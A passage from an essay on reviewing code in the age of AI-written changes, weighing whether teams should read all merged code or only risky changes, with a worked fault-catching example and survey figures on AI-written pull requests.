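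A better property is that the function reports a clash if and only if both bookings would occupy the room at the same time. A person can judge this property without reading any code, and it is much easier to get right than the function. Proof is therefore most useful when the requirement is short and the code is long. It helps less with a request such as "make this page easier to use", which nobody can state precisely enough to prove.

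### Read everything, or only what is risky?

Agarwal and colleagues also collected arguments about code review from blogs and Reddit. They had a model sort the statements in 3,100 documents, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. The result describes what practitioners believe but doesn't test whether they are right. The collection includes two opposing positions on how much code people should read.

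According to the first view, people must understand all the code they merge. One writer says, "If it is not understood, it is not owned." Reading changes teaches a team how its program works, and the team needs that knowledge to fix failures and review later changes. A team that only skims may therefore become less able to review code properly over time, even if its members' individual skills don't decline. Supporters can also point out that a small change that looks routine can do great damage, and that reviewers may have to read it to recognize the danger.

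The opposing view is that nobody can properly read all the code now being produced, so a rule that requires it will lead reviewers to approve code they haven't read. Another writer says, "The goal isn't to put human eyes on all the code." On this view, people should review changes to payments, passwords or customer data, and automated checks should handle the rest.

The second position depends on how well a team can tell which changes are risky. The invented team's reviewers have 500 hours, enough to skim all 5,000 changes and catch 30 of the 100 faults, or to read 1,000 changes carefully and catch 60% of the faults in those. Careful reading catches more faults only if those 1,000 changes contain more than 50 of the 100. The reviewers would catch 36 if the team chose well enough to include 60 faults, but only 12 if it chose no better than chance and included 20.

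Counting all faults equally is unfair to the second position, since the point of choosing risky changes to review is to prevent the worst harm. A team might reasonably accept catching fewer faults overall if it catches more of the serious ones. But it has to check whether it is choosing well, which it could do by having people carefully read a random sample of the changes it classed as safe and count the serious faults.

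A weaker form of the first position is also tenable, in which the person who submits a change must understand it even if no second person reads it. The survey suggests that reviewers would welcome this. For AI-written pull requests, 34% chose a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change as what they would most like to receive, compared with 16% for pull requests written by a person.

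That would return much of the work to the person who used AI to save time, and would cancel some of the time saved. In April 2026, the average developer at the company with the doubling target changed about 12,500 lines of code in 15 active days. Understanding all of it would have meant reading more than 800 changed lines a day.
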